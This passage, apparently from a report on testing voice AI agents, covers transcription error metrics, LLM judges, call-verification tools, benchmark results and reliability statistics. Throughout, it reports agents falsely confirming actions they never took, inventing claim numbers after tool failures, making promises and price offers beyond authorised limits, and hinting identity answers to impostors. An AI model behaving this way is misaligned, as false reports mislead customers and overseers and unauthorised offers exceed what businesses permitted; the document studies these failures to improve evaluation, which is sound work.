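Because of cases like this, some researchers score names, codes and amounts separately, as Bogavelli and colleagues do in EVA-Bench. Such words are too rare to affect the overall word error rate much. In the test set of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), names made up 183 of 10,776 words. Deepgram's speech-to-text was 9.7 percentage points less accurate on names than on other words, which added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. The two freight cascades had word error rates of 6% and 5% but got about 13% of the sums of money wrong. When the haulier corrected himself from "eighteen thousand"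 to "eighteen thousand five hundred", speech-to-text usually dropped the "five hundred". In 11 of the 12 cascade replies that showed what the agent had understood, the agent used 18,000.

A low word error rate is also a poor guide to which system will get the important values right. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech-to-text systems on 300 recordings of workplace dictation containing 1,482 values such as email addresses and order numbers. The rank correlation between word error rate and values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with fewer word errors always recovered more values. The system with the lowest word error rate came twelfth for exact values. An earlier version of the study found a correlation of −0.73 with 12 systems and a count of word errors that was stricter about formatting, so the strength of the link depends partly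 on the counting method. Even the best system recovered every value in only 68.7% of the recordings.

Accuracy also depends on the type of value. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents captured phone numbers correctly on all three attempts 46.7% of the time, but medication names only 1.7% of the time. The clinic would therefore learn more from separate scores for medications, dates and booking codes than from one combined score.

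Daily instead counts only the errors that would change the agent's response. It ignores "gonna" for "going to" but counts "review my prescription" for "renew my prescription". This is closer to what the clinic wants to know, but Daily uses a language model to decide which errors matter, so the result is no longer a simple calculation.

### Who checks the reference transcript?

The formula assumes that the reference transcript is correct. For its standard measure of an agent's speech-to-text, Coval makes the reference by running its own speech-to-text on the simulated caller's voice. If Coval's system and the clinic's both transcribe the code as BK7T2, the clinic's agent gets a perfect score. If only Coval's system gets the code wrong, the agent's score includes an error it didn't make.

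de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, measured this effect while comparing programs that remove noise from speech. When they replaced correct transcripts with a speech-to-text system's own transcripts of the clean recordings, accuracy scores rose by about two percentage points. With two of the systems, the ranking of the noise-removal programs changed in 17% and 19% of repeated samples. Here the same system produced both the reference and the transcript under test, so the bias should be smaller if Coval and the clinic use different ones. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) follows this principle by taking its reference from the highest-ranked system other than the one under test.

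Different systems can still share a weakness, particularly for unusual words. A speech-to-text system may also write what a speaker probably meant to say, which hides a fault in the speech itself. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which one system wrote "style" for the rare word "stile" although two others recognised it. Human checking can catch such errors. For its benchmark, Daily had a language model write the first transcripts, and people then corrected them while listening to the audio. *WER is Unaware* (2025) used the same method for recordings of patients.

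Coval also lets a client supply the correct transcript with an uploaded recording. This removes the second speech-to-text system from the comparison, but works only with recorded callers. The clinic has to decide what "correct" means. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 systems on stuttered speech, once against everything the speaker said and once against the intended sentence without the repetitions, and the rankings differed. For an agent that books appointments, the intended sentence is probably the better choice, as long as the transcriber keeps corrections such as "Tuesday, no, Thursday".

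Another Coval metric, Transcription Error, compares an existing transcript with a new one that Coval makes from the audio. By default, it scores the agent's side of the call. It ignores a replaced word if the two versions have a similarity of at least 0.8, so that "color" for "colour" doesn't count as an error. This filter could also hide a wrong character in a booking code, depending on how Coval calculates similarity. If it used the share of matching characters, BK7D2 and BK7T2 would have a similarity of exactly 0.8, because four of their five characters match, and the metric would ignore the error.

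A second filter ignores missing or wrong words when Coval's speech-to-text has low confidence in its own version. Errors in names and codes seem especially likely to be ignored for this reason. It is unclear whether either filter applies to the separate measure of the agent's speech-to-text. The clinic can switch both filters off for Transcription Error, or submit a call with a known mistake in a code and see whether Coval highlights it.

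### Good audio and the wrong action

An agent could score perfectly on all these measures and still not do what the patient wanted. For example, it could answer within half a second in a clear voice, correctly transcribe "Please move my appointment to Thursday" and then cancel the appointment instead of moving it.

GPT-Live had the most accurate transcripts of the three freight agents, with a word error rate of 1.5% and errors in 2.9% of the sums of money. But in 61 of its 77 calls, it promised the haulier a benefit, such as priority for the next job, that the offers tool had not recorded. The two cascades did this in 16 and 20 calls. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos, although the shipper's maximum was 21,000 and the pricing tool had rejected the amounts the agent tried.

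## Judging whether the caller's problem was solved

A call can succeed in three senses: the caller is satisfied, the agent said the right things, or the company's records contain the right change. Suppose a patient asks a clinic to move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday at three. If the agent says "You're booked for Thursday at three" but never changes the diary, the patient is satisfied but arrives on Thursday without an appointment. If the agent changes the diary correctly but says "Friday", the record is right but the patient misses the appointment. If the agent moves the appointment without asking for a date of birth, the patient is satisfied and the diary is right, but a stranger could have moved the appointment in the same way.

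Users are usually more satisfied with assistants that complete more of the task. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a high correlation, 0.87, between users' ratings of voice assistants and the share of task steps the assistants completed. The exceptions were small. An assistant built on GPT-4o mini completed 64.1% of the steps and got an average rating of 4.27 out of 6, while one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.2% but got 4.43.

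Ratings are less useful when the agent misreports what it did. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, and found that some users were unhappy with tasks the agent had fully completed, while others were content with failed tasks. In one group of tasks that had gone wrong, users were more satisfied when the agent had misreported the outcome.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

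To use an LLM judge, the client writes a question about the call and lists the conditions for each answer. Coval sends this prompt and the transcript to a large language model, which returns a verdict with an explanation. The verdict can be YES or NO, a category or a number. For questions about tone of voice, Coval can send the recording too.

One of Coval's sample prompts is for judging whether the assistant resolved the user's main issue. The judge should return YES if any of seven conditions holds, such as the user saying "Perfect, thank you" or acknowledging an action the assistant completed. It should return NO if any of seven other conditions holds, such as the user having to ask the same question again.

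In the clinic's false confirmation, the patient says thank you, so this prompt produces a YES. Nearly all its conditions concern what the two speakers say, and nothing in the transcript contradicts the agent. The prompt also doesn't specify which answer to give when conditions on both lists hold. For example, a patient who objects to the first time offered but gladly accepts the second has expressed dissatisfaction with a proposed solution and also confirmed that the problem is solved, so two runs of the judge could easily give different answers.

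Expected behaviours, which the clinic writes into each test case, are more specific. The judge marks each one MET, NOT_MET or UNKNOWN. Coval warns that vague criteria such as "Agent schedules the appointment" often come back as UNKNOWN, and suggests "Agent confirms the appointment date, time, and provider name" instead. A judge can check the new version against the transcript much more reliably, but it tests what the agent said rather than whether the appointment went into the diary.

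Workflow verification has the same limit. The client describes the steps the agent should follow, such as identifying the type of appointment, collecting the patient's details, scheduling and confirming. Coval then checks the transcript against these steps and reports a single score for the whole path. This check can reveal that the agent skipped the patient's details, but it is less likely to reveal that the agent talked about scheduling the appointment without actually booking it.

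### Checking the trace and the diary

The judge needs the trace as well as the transcript to catch a false confirmation. Coval's *evaluating tool calls* gives the example of an insurance agent that helps a driver who has locked the keys in the car. The agent says it has sent a locksmith, who will arrive in about 35 minutes, and gives the claim number RA-90412. The trace shows whether the dispatch tool returned that number and that time. In the example, the tool was unavailable in 12 of 340 calls, and the client wants to know whether the agent told callers this or made up a claim number.

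Coval's prompt for this case tells the judge to return NO if the agent states a specific fact that no earlier tool call retrieved, or invents a value after a tool has failed. The client has to switch on a setting that adds the trace to the prompt, because by default the judge gets only the transcript. Coval also suggests having the judge fall back on the transcript if the trace is missing. This keeps the metric running, but if the clinic's tracing breaks, false confirmations will pass again, perhaps unnoticed. It would be safer for the judge to withhold a verdict on those calls.

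A trace records what the diary software returned to the agent. To check the diary itself, the clinic can use Coval's API State Matcher metric, which sends a web request to the diary, extracts one field from the response and compares it with the expected value, such as "Thursday". The metric returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, without using a language model. It would detect the false confirmation, but it can't detect whether the agent asked for a date of birth or told the patient the wrong day.

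This check also needs a separate appointment calendar for each call. If 20 simulated patients phone at once and several use the same test record, one call may pass because another call moved the appointment.

### A bank's card line

Veris AI, a competitor of Coval, has published two benchmarks that grade an agent's words and actions together. The first, *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 voice agents in the role of "Riley", who answers the card line of a fictional bank. Riley has five tools to look up a customer, find a card, change its status (freeze, cancel or activate), order a replacement and update a delivery. Each of the 100 scenarios has its own copy of the bank's database and a simulated caller with a private goal. In 32 scenarios the caller pressures the agent, for example by claiming to be a branch manager.

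Every agent went through the scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 calls. Completion rates ranged from 43.0% for a cascade made entirely of NVIDIA models to 71.0% for one built with Pipecat. Only 55 calls failed to connect, so most failures happened during the conversation. The agents did worst in scenarios that needed several dependent actions, completing 52.2% of those calls.

An LLM judge read the transcript, the tool calls and the database rows the tools returned, and checked each call against one to three fixed assertions. A call counted as complete only if every assertion passed. In one call, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The trace contained a single replacement request and no cancellation, but a judge with only the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the agent.

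Checking only the database would miss other failures. In one scenario, the caller fails the identity check and then tries to find out which answer was wrong. Agents passed in only 13 of 33 calls. An agent could refuse to touch the account, leaving the database correct, but still tell an impostor which detail to correct before trying again.

The bank also requires Riley to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents followed the procedure in 1 call out of 33. A judge needs the order of events to detect this failure, and the caller may be satisfied despite it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier studies of text agents in which checks of the final database credited runs that had broken the procedure or returned nothing.

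Some benchmarks score words and actions separately and then combine the results, as Bogavelli and colleagues do in EVA-Bench. Meyer and colleagues argue that some requirements can't be split like this. The rule "Do not change the account before the caller has passed the identity check" concerns the order of a spoken answer and a tool call, so the judge needs to see both on one timeline. EVA-Bench adds a field to its records for identity checks. This works for that rule, but a designer has to foresee each rule of this kind.

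A review of the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed assertions found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 cases, no tool call supported the agent's claim. In four, the claim contradicted a tool's result, and in the other nine, the agent announced something too early or misdescribed the account's current state. The true number may be higher, because the review counted only cases where the judge's explanation mentioned the mismatch.

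### A utility's billing line

The second benchmark, VAmoS Energy, is harder. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran it in late September and describe it in *VAmoS Part Deux*. The agent, "Rory", answers an electricity company's billing line and has 16 tools that connect to a replica of Stripe, the payments service, and to Apache Fineract, an open-source loan system that manages payment plans. Each call starts with fresh copies of both. Customers make two to four requests, may be calm or angry, and phone from a quiet room, a street, a café or a room with the television on.

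The tasks are difficult by design. Meyer and colleagues combined 112 single requests into 2,008 longer calls, keeping a combination only if each request was still valid after the earlier ones. They then estimated each combination's difficulty from trial runs with a reference agent and selected 100 difficult ones. The reference agent had succeeded on 94 of the 112 single requests but only 27 of 106 calls with four requests. Because 64 of the final 100 tasks have four requests, completion rates on this benchmark are a poor guide to how often agents fail on an ordinary billing call.

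Each call has to pass three assertions:

- The agent must not use an account tool or reveal account details before the customer has passed the identity check.
- The successful account changes must be exactly the expected ones, in the right order and with the right values.
- The agent must meet the task's other requirements, such as stating the correct balance or reading out an email address for confirmation.

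Fourteen systems attempted each task three times, making 4,200 calls in total. Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 calls because of faults in the benchmark. The simulated caller deviated from its instructions in 305 of these, the judge gave a wrong verdict in 60, and the platform lost the session in 37. Thirty-six of the excluded calls had passed. The results below cover the remaining 3,798 calls. A bundled platform is a cascade that one vendor hosts as a single service.

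| System | Design | Completed (%) | Median response delay (s) | Cost per call ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok Voice | Speech-to-speech | 44.7 | 2.64 | 0.210 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Speech-to-speech | 40.1 | 1.66 | 0.193 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live 1 | Speech-to-speech | 39.2 | 1.62 | 0.192 |
| OpenAI Realtime 2.1 | Speech-to-speech | 37.9 | 2.12 | 0.633 |
| ElevenLabs | Bundled platform | 36.4 | 2.18 | 0.272 |
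| OpenAI Realtime | Speech-to-speech | 33.6 | 2.32 | 0.607 |
| LiveKit | Cascade | 29.4 | 2.96 | 0.077 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Speech-to-speech | 25.6 | 2.66 | 0.199 |
| Mistral | Cascade | 22.7 | 3.75 | 0.279 |
| Gradium | Cascade | 21.3 | 2.42 | 0.120 |
| Vapi | Bundled platform | 20.5 | 2.08 | 0.271 |
| Deepgram | Bundled platform | 19.8 | 2.04 | 0.193 |
| Hugging Face | Cascade | 19.0 | 5.28 | 0.053 |
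| Pipecat | Cascade | 17.3 | 1.96 | 0.109 |

The table is a poor guide to which vendor to choose. Meyer and colleagues tested one configuration per vendor and built the connections themselves, so any mistakes they made count against the systems. For instance, they connected OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and switched it off for Vapi. A vendor's engineers might do much better. The uncertainty ranges of the top three systems also overlap.

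Pipecat's results show how much a ranking can depend on the test. It came first on the bank's card line and last on the utility's billing line, using the same families of speech and language models both times. LiveKit, which also used those models, was less than a point behind Pipecat on the first benchmark and 12 points ahead on the second. The clinic would learn more from running two or three candidates on its own test cases than from these rankings.

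Television lowered completion rates the most. Across all systems, completion was 38.7% with no background noise, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with the television on. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. Agents mistook the broadcast for the customer's speech and answered it, or broke off their own replies. The noise was quiet, about 25 decibels below a fixed reference level for speech, which would count as excellent on Coval's scale for background noise. The exact difference could vary during a call, but street noise at the same setting did no measurable harm, so television seems to cause trouble because it contains speech.

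The completion rate also fell as customers made more requests, from 56.3% with two requests to 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. The tasks were different, so the number of requests may not explain the whole decline. Angry customers got slightly better results than calm ones (30.4% against 27.8%), but the two groups also had different tasks. Agents transferred angry customers to a person more often (7.6% of calls against 4.1%), although no task called for a transfer.

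The agents followed the identity-check rule in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes in only 54.8%. An agent can satisfy the identity rule by doing nothing, so a high score on it doesn't show that the agent is useful. Both of these assertions passed in about 55% of the calls with a verdict, and all three passed in about 30%. So in roughly a quarter of calls, the agent made the right changes but failed on something else, such as a wrong or missing figure.

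### Satisfied callers, failed calls

In 2,072 calls, the simulated caller declared that it had achieved its goal, but 1,122 of those calls (54.2%) failed verification. If all 2,072 are among the counted calls, a business that relied on the caller's opinion would report a success rate of about 55%, nearly twice the verified rate of 29.1%. It would also miss about 150 calls that passed verification without the caller declaring the goal met.

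This call is invented, but its requests and fault come from the benchmark. A customer wants to switch to paperless billing and then hear the current balance. The agent checks the customer's identity, reads out the email address on file and asks whether it is correct. The customer says yes and immediately asks about the balance. The agent goes straight to the new question without calling the tool that changes the billing setting. It looks up the balance, states it correctly and wrongly adds that paperless billing is all set.

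The customer hears a good answer to both requests and hangs up satisfied. The judge finds that the agent checked the customer's identity before opening the account, read out the email address and gave the right balance. But it fails the call because the tool results show no successful change to the billing setting, and the customer still gets a paper bill the next month. A judge using Coval's sample prompt for resolved issues would have returned YES, because the customer accepted the outcome.

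More careful instructions to the simulated caller don't remove the problem. Bogavelli and colleagues tell theirs to stay on the line until the agent reports that it has completed the action, and not to accept a promise such as "I'll do that". This stops the caller from hanging up too early, but the caller will still accept a false report of success. A real customer couldn't detect the false report during the call either, so a satisfaction survey straight afterwards would also miss the fault.

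The 54.2% includes calls that failed for reasons other than the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. A call also fails if the agent states the wrong limit for a payment plan or sets up the plan before quoting its terms, and the customer may not know the rule. The rate also depends on the tasks, which Meyer and colleagues chose for their difficulty. With easier tasks, more calls would pass, so a satisfied caller would more often be right.

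### How far can the clinic trust the judge?

The judge in VAmoS Energy is given narrow questions that specify the value to look for, the tolerance, the topic and the part of the call that counts as evidence. To test this approach, Meyer and colleagues also wrote a checker in ordinary code that used fixed rules to recognise phrases and spoken numbers. They ran the code and two language models on the same 744 checks from 97 calls. One model's results matched the code's on 99.1% of the checks, and the other's matched on 98.9%.

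Agreement was a little lower for whole calls, because one wrong check can change the verdict. Each model matched the code on 85 of the 88 calls that the code could score completely. A judge that received the assertions as ordinary prose matched the code on only 76. Meyer and colleagues changed how they presented the evidence as well as the wording, so they can't say which change helped more.

The two models disagreed with the code 15 times in total. On review, the model was right in seven cases and the code in eight. All the code's errors came from misinterpreting speech. It sometimes confused a postal code with a quantity, or the number of payments with the number of months. When the models were wrong, they had either overlooked evidence, such as a setting that the agent had switched off and on again, or given a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had just quoted.

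High agreement doesn't show that either checker is accurate. Both worked from the same records, so if a tool result was missing from the trace, both could reach the same wrong verdict. The comparison also took place before the main run, and Meyer and colleagues changed some assertions afterwards.

Agreement can also be high by chance when most answers are the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an automatic rule with an LLM judge on 1,917 traces. Both assessed whether evidence from the agent's tools supported its answer, and they agreed 77.6% of the time. The rule said yes in 20.9% of cases and the judge in 6.4%. If each had handed out its answers at random in those proportions, both would have said yes in 1.3% of cases and no in 74.0%, so they would have agreed about 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two achieved:

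κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Meyer and colleagues don't report kappa for their 744 checks, but they break the results down by type of check. One of the lower agreement rates was for whether the agent had quoted a payment plan and waited for the customer before creating it. One model agreed with the code on 32 of those 34 checks.

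*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that several popular correlation statistics reduce to the same number for yes-or-no criteria, so reporting many of them adds little. The clinic would learn more by counting how many bad calls the judge passed and how many good calls it failed.

Meyer and colleagues checked their main run for both wrong passes and wrong failures. They first audited 72 calls, half of them passes, and found no wrong verdicts. If those calls had been a random sample, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 4%. They then examined 116 calls in which they suspected an error and found that the judge had failed 43 good calls and passed one bad one. The most common cause was an outdated interruption marker in the records, followed by wrongly applied tolerances. These results suggest that the judge was more often too harsh than too lenient.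 But wrong passes look less suspicious to an auditor, so this kind of search may find fewer of them.

The judge also treated successful tool results as proof that the account had changed, without querying the two billing systems. Meyer and colleagues used those systems' records only in the audit. They had neither a final database check nor a set of calls with human verdicts for VAmoS Bench, so they give no estimate of the judge's accuracy on that benchmark.

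Judges may perform much worse with less precise criteria. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on agents that handle real transactions, and the judge caught only about one in five defects. The paper recommends using the measured miss rate to correct the quality score. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 840 calls are failures and the judge catches 20 of them with no false alarms. The clinic would report a success rate of 97.6%, when the true rate is 88.1%.

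### Human review

To measure its own judge's miss rate, the clinic needs people to review a sample of calls, including some that the judge passed. The clinic can then use Coval's human-labelling tools to compare the reviewers' verdicts with the judge's.

By default, each reviewer works alone. Coval's *improving metrics with human review* also describes a shared mode, in which a reviewer who opens a call sees any verdict a colleague has already entered. This saves work but makes the second opinion less independent. The default is better if the clinic wants to know whether two people would reach the same verdict. If the receptionists disagree about whether an appointment was "confirmed", the criterion probably needs rewriting before the clinic concludes that the judge is at fault.

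Coval's *human review* does not include workflow verification or the tool-call metrics among the metric types that people can label. The clinic would have to check those by comparing a sample of results with the traces by hand.

A higher agreement rate doesn't always mean a better judge. Coval's *review-llm-annotations-and-improve-prompt*, a procedure for AI coding assistants on skills.sh, offers three ways to settle disagreements: change the prompt, change the human verdicts to match the judge's, or do some of each. Reviewers make mistakes, so correcting a verdict can be right. But if the clinic changes every disputed verdict to match the judge's, agreement reaches 100% and the judge is no better. A prompt adjusted to fit 50 reviewed calls may also do worse on the next 50, so the procedure suggests a new round of simulations and reviews after each change.

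The reviewers also need to see the trace, but the procedure collects only the transcript, the reviewer's notes and the judge's explanation. A receptionist who reads "You're booked for Thursday at three", followed by the patient's thanks, would probably mark the call as resolved. The judge would reach the same verdict, and Coval would count the call as an agreement even though the appointment is still on Tuesday. Before entering a verdict on a call like this, the reviewer should open the trace and check the test diary.

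## How many simulated calls show that an agent is reliable

Because identical calls can turn out differently, reliability is a rate over repeated calls, and researchers compute it in three ways. The simplest, pass@1, is the share of all calls that succeed. pass@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share in which all k succeed. If a test case has the same success chance p on every call, then for that case:

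pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test set is the average over its cases.

Suppose the clinic has only two test cases. The agent always manages to move an appointment (p = 1.0) but manages to change the patient's doctor only half the time (p = 0.5). Its pass@1 is 0.75. With three attempts per case, pass@3 is the average of 1 and 0.875, or 0.94, and pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.125, or 0.56. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three numbers.

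pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate ten drafts and keep the one that works. A patient makes one call, so a high pass@k is little comfort. pass^k is more useful to the clinic because it shows whether failures cluster. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on both test cases also has a pass@1 of 0.75, but its pass^3 is only 0.42. Both agents fail equally many patients. But the clinic can rescue the first one by sending requests for a new doctor to the receptionist, and nothing so simple would help with the second.

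### Clean calls and rare failures

If an agent fails in a fraction f of its calls, the chance of n calls in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n, assuming the calls are independent. For a failure rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 calls. So 300 calls without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, since a worse agent would produce such a run less than one time in 20. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n calls without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is slightly too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula. The times in the table assume that each call lasts four minutes and that 20 calls run at once.

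| Calls without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | above 63% | 4 minutes |
| 30 | above 9.5% | 8 minutes |
| 300 | above 1% | 1 hour |
| 840 | above 0.36% | 2.8 hours |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 100 hours |

One failure in 300 calls raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

A clinic could reasonably require that a fault such as reading out another patient's records occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 calls. The 30,000 calls needed to test for this would cost $6,000 for the agent alone at 20 cents a call, which is roughly what the leading systems cost on the electricity company's billing line.

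These bounds also assume that the clinic notices every failure. If its judge catches a fraction c of them, the bound becomes about 3/(n × c). With a judge that catches one defect in five, as in *Catching One in Five*, 300 apparently clean calls rule out only failure rates above 5%. False alarms also take time to check. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of good calls would flag about 300 of the 30,000, and somebody would have to listen to them to find out whether any really failed.

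### Comparing two versions

Most current agents fail far too often to complete 300 calls without a failure, so the clinic will usually have to estimate a success rate. If its agent succeeds in 90% of 840 independent calls, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with about 11 points for 30 calls.

Detecting a change takes many more calls than most people would guess. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the clinic needs roughly this many calls for each version:

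n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 calls per version. Testing both versions therefore takes 3,540 calls, or nearly 12 hours with 20 running in parallel. Detecting a fall to 80% takes only about 200 calls per version, and a fall to 89% takes about 14,750. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of calls, because the formula squares the difference.

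The clinic can make fewer calls if it runs both versions on the same test cases, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. In the earlier example of 30 simple cases with 95% success and 10 harder ones with 50%, this would cut the number of calls needed by about a quarter.

### What one to three repeats can show

Coval suggests one to three repeats for a first run, which is a sensible way to find broken features. A fault that occurs on every call will appear on the first, and one that occurs on half the calls has an 88% chance of appearing within three. But a fault that occurs on one call in ten has only a 27% chance, and the clinic would need 29 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

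Three repeats are also too few to tell a case the agent handles poorly from one that failed by chance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of the clinic's 40 cases, an average of about 11 cases will show at least one failure in three calls, even though no case is harder than the others. A developer who rewrites the prompt to fix those 11 is reacting to chance failures, and will probably conclude that the rewrite worked when the cases pass on the next run. It would be better to rerun the 11 cases 30 times each before changing anything, which takes 330 calls, or a little over an hour.

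### EVA-Bench: five attempts at every scenario

*EVA-Bench*, which Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow released in May 2026, repeats each scenario often enough to measure consistency. Its 213 scenarios are 50 calls to an airline, 83 to the human-resources department of a healthcare employer and 80 to a company's IT help desk. An airline scenario needs about three tool calls on average, and the others need more than eight. Before testing any voice agents, the researchers gave the scenarios to three leading language models in text and kept only those that at least one model could solve. Each of the 12 voice systems then attempted every scenario five times, which makes 1,065 calls per system.

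A call passes on accuracy only if the final database exactly matches the correct one, the agent sticks to the facts and the company's policy, and its voice pronounces names, codes and amounts correctly. A call passes on experience if the agent's timing is good, its replies are short enough to follow by ear and the conversation keeps moving towards a solution. A call that misses any one condition fails on that dimension.

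The simulated caller gets a goal and a decision tree, which might tell it to accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and otherwise decline. An LLM judge checks whether the caller followed its instructions. In the 714 calls the judge flagged across four systems, the caller hung up too early in 63.9% and departed from the decision tree in 52.9%, and information was missing in 28.6% (many calls had more than one fault). Another model checks the caller's speech for mispronounced names and codes, and the benchmark reruns any call that fails either check.

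Such checks matter much more for pass^k than for pass@1. The benchmark reran 12.0% of calls, almost always because of the caller's behaviour. If all of those calls had counted as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 0.88 on pass@1 but only 0.53 (0.88 to the fifth power) on pass^5.

Bogavelli and colleagues tested the judges that score the agents by comparing them with human linguists on four measures. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 to 0.85 between judge and human, similar to the 0.74 to 0.83 between two humans. When they reduced the ratings to pass or fail, agreement was weakest on whether the conversation kept moving, at 0.66 between judge and human and 0.55 between humans. So that part of the experience score depends on a question people often disagree about. The database check and the timing score don't use a judge.

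The table gives the main results. A hybrid is a system in which one model listens and reasons and a separate one speaks.

| System | Design | Accuracy pass@1 | Accuracy pass@5 | Accuracy pass^5 | Experience pass@1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | Cascade | 0.504 | 0.809 | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash + Conversational v3 | Cascade | 0.490 | 0.730 | 0.269 | 0.024 |
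| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 0.467 | 0.710 | 0.283 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 0.431 | 0.812 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Parakeet + Gemma 4 31B + Kokoro | Cascade | 0.403 | 0.748 | 0.169 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 0.292 | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.589 |
| Ultravox Realtime | Hybrid | 0.270 | 0.503 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Ink-Whisper + Haiku 4.5 + Sonic 3 | Cascade | 0.234 | 0.516 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
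| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 mini + Aura-2 | Cascade | 0.210 | 0.448 | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Cohere + Gemma 4 26B + Voxtral | Cascade | 0.207 | 0.416 | 0.060 | 0.209 |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5 27B + Voxtral | Cascade | 0.205 | 0.518 | 0.033 | 0.273 |
| GPT-Realtime mini | Speech-to-speech | 0.163 | 0.318 | 0.059 | 0.406 |

No system exceeded 0.5 on both accuracy and experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest. The cascade with GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy but passed the experience test in fewer than one call in 100, mostly because it took more than five seconds on average to reply when it had to use a tool. Bogavelli and colleagues used each system's default turn-detection settings and none of the usual methods for hiding a delay. They expect that tuning would raise the scores.

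Accuracy is low partly because the standard is strict. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database exactly right in 73.9% of calls but met the accuracy standard in only 46.7%. Much of the difference comes from policy violations, such as changing a record without the caller's explicit consent. Across all systems, 61% of calls contained at least one policy violation. A business that cares only about the final record would rate these agents much higher.

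The median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 on accuracy was 0.44. The cascade with GPT-5.4 leads on pass@1, the Gemini hybrid on pass@5 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 on pass^5, although the leaders' margins of error overlap on each measure. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026), which covers an earlier version of the benchmark with 50 airline scenarios and three attempts at each, also reports a substantial gap for all 20 systems tested.

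The true gap is probably wider than 0.44, because EVA-Bench's method tends to overestimate pass^5. It raises the share of successes in each scenario to the fifth power, so a scenario with four successes in five attempts contributes 0.8^5, or 0.33, where a strict count would give it zero. If a scenario's true chance of success is one half, the probability of five straight successes is 0.03, but this method gives 0.11 on average.

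The scores also show that failures were concentrated in some scenarios. If the cascade with GPT-5.4 had the same 50.4% chance of success in every scenario, its pass@5 would be about 0.97 and its pass^5, by EVA-Bench's method, about 0.11. The actual values are 0.809 and 0.217. The agent failed all five attempts in 19% of scenarios and was much more dependable in others. A business that identifies the scenarios where the agent consistently fails can keep those requests away from it.

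To test noise and accents, Bogavelli and colleagues reran 90 of the scenarios three times each with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise and with both. The largest average fall for any one system was 0.314, with accent and noise combined. Two systems fell by that much, the cascade with GPT-5.4 in task completion and the cascade with GPT-5.4 mini in turn-taking. Most systems lost much less. With both combined, task completion fell by about 18 percentage points on average in the cascades and by five in the speech-to-speech systems. With the accent alone, the cascades fell by ten points, and the speech-to-speech systems' accuracy showed no clear change. But the French-accented caller also had a different voice, which may account for some of the loss.

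### The same tasks in text and in speech

EVA-Bench can't show how much worse an agent performs by phone than in text, because its published results don't include text scores for the same agents. *τ-Voice* comes closer to measuring that difference. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Princeton University released the benchmark in March 2026. Ray and colleagues took 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark and kept the tools, policies and databases the same. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI attempted the tasks on a clean line and in realistic conditions with noise, accents and interruptions. All scores are pass@1, in percent.

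| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Best voice agent, clean | Best voice agent, realistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 278 | 85 | 54 | 51 | 38 |
| Retail (114) | 81 | 76 | 71 | 45 |
| Airline (50) | 83 | 53 | 48 | 40 |
| Telecom (114) | 90 | 34 | 58 | 40 |

Much of the fall from 85% to 51% probably came from weaker reasoning rather than from speech itself. The voice agents ran on different models from GPT-5, which can reason silently for as long as it needs. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason in this way, and the best voice agent on a clean line was only three points behind it overall and well ahead in telecom. A later result also supports this explanation. Ray and colleagues report in an update that a voice model from xAI with built-in reasoning reached 67% in April, 29 points more than the best score about two months earlier.

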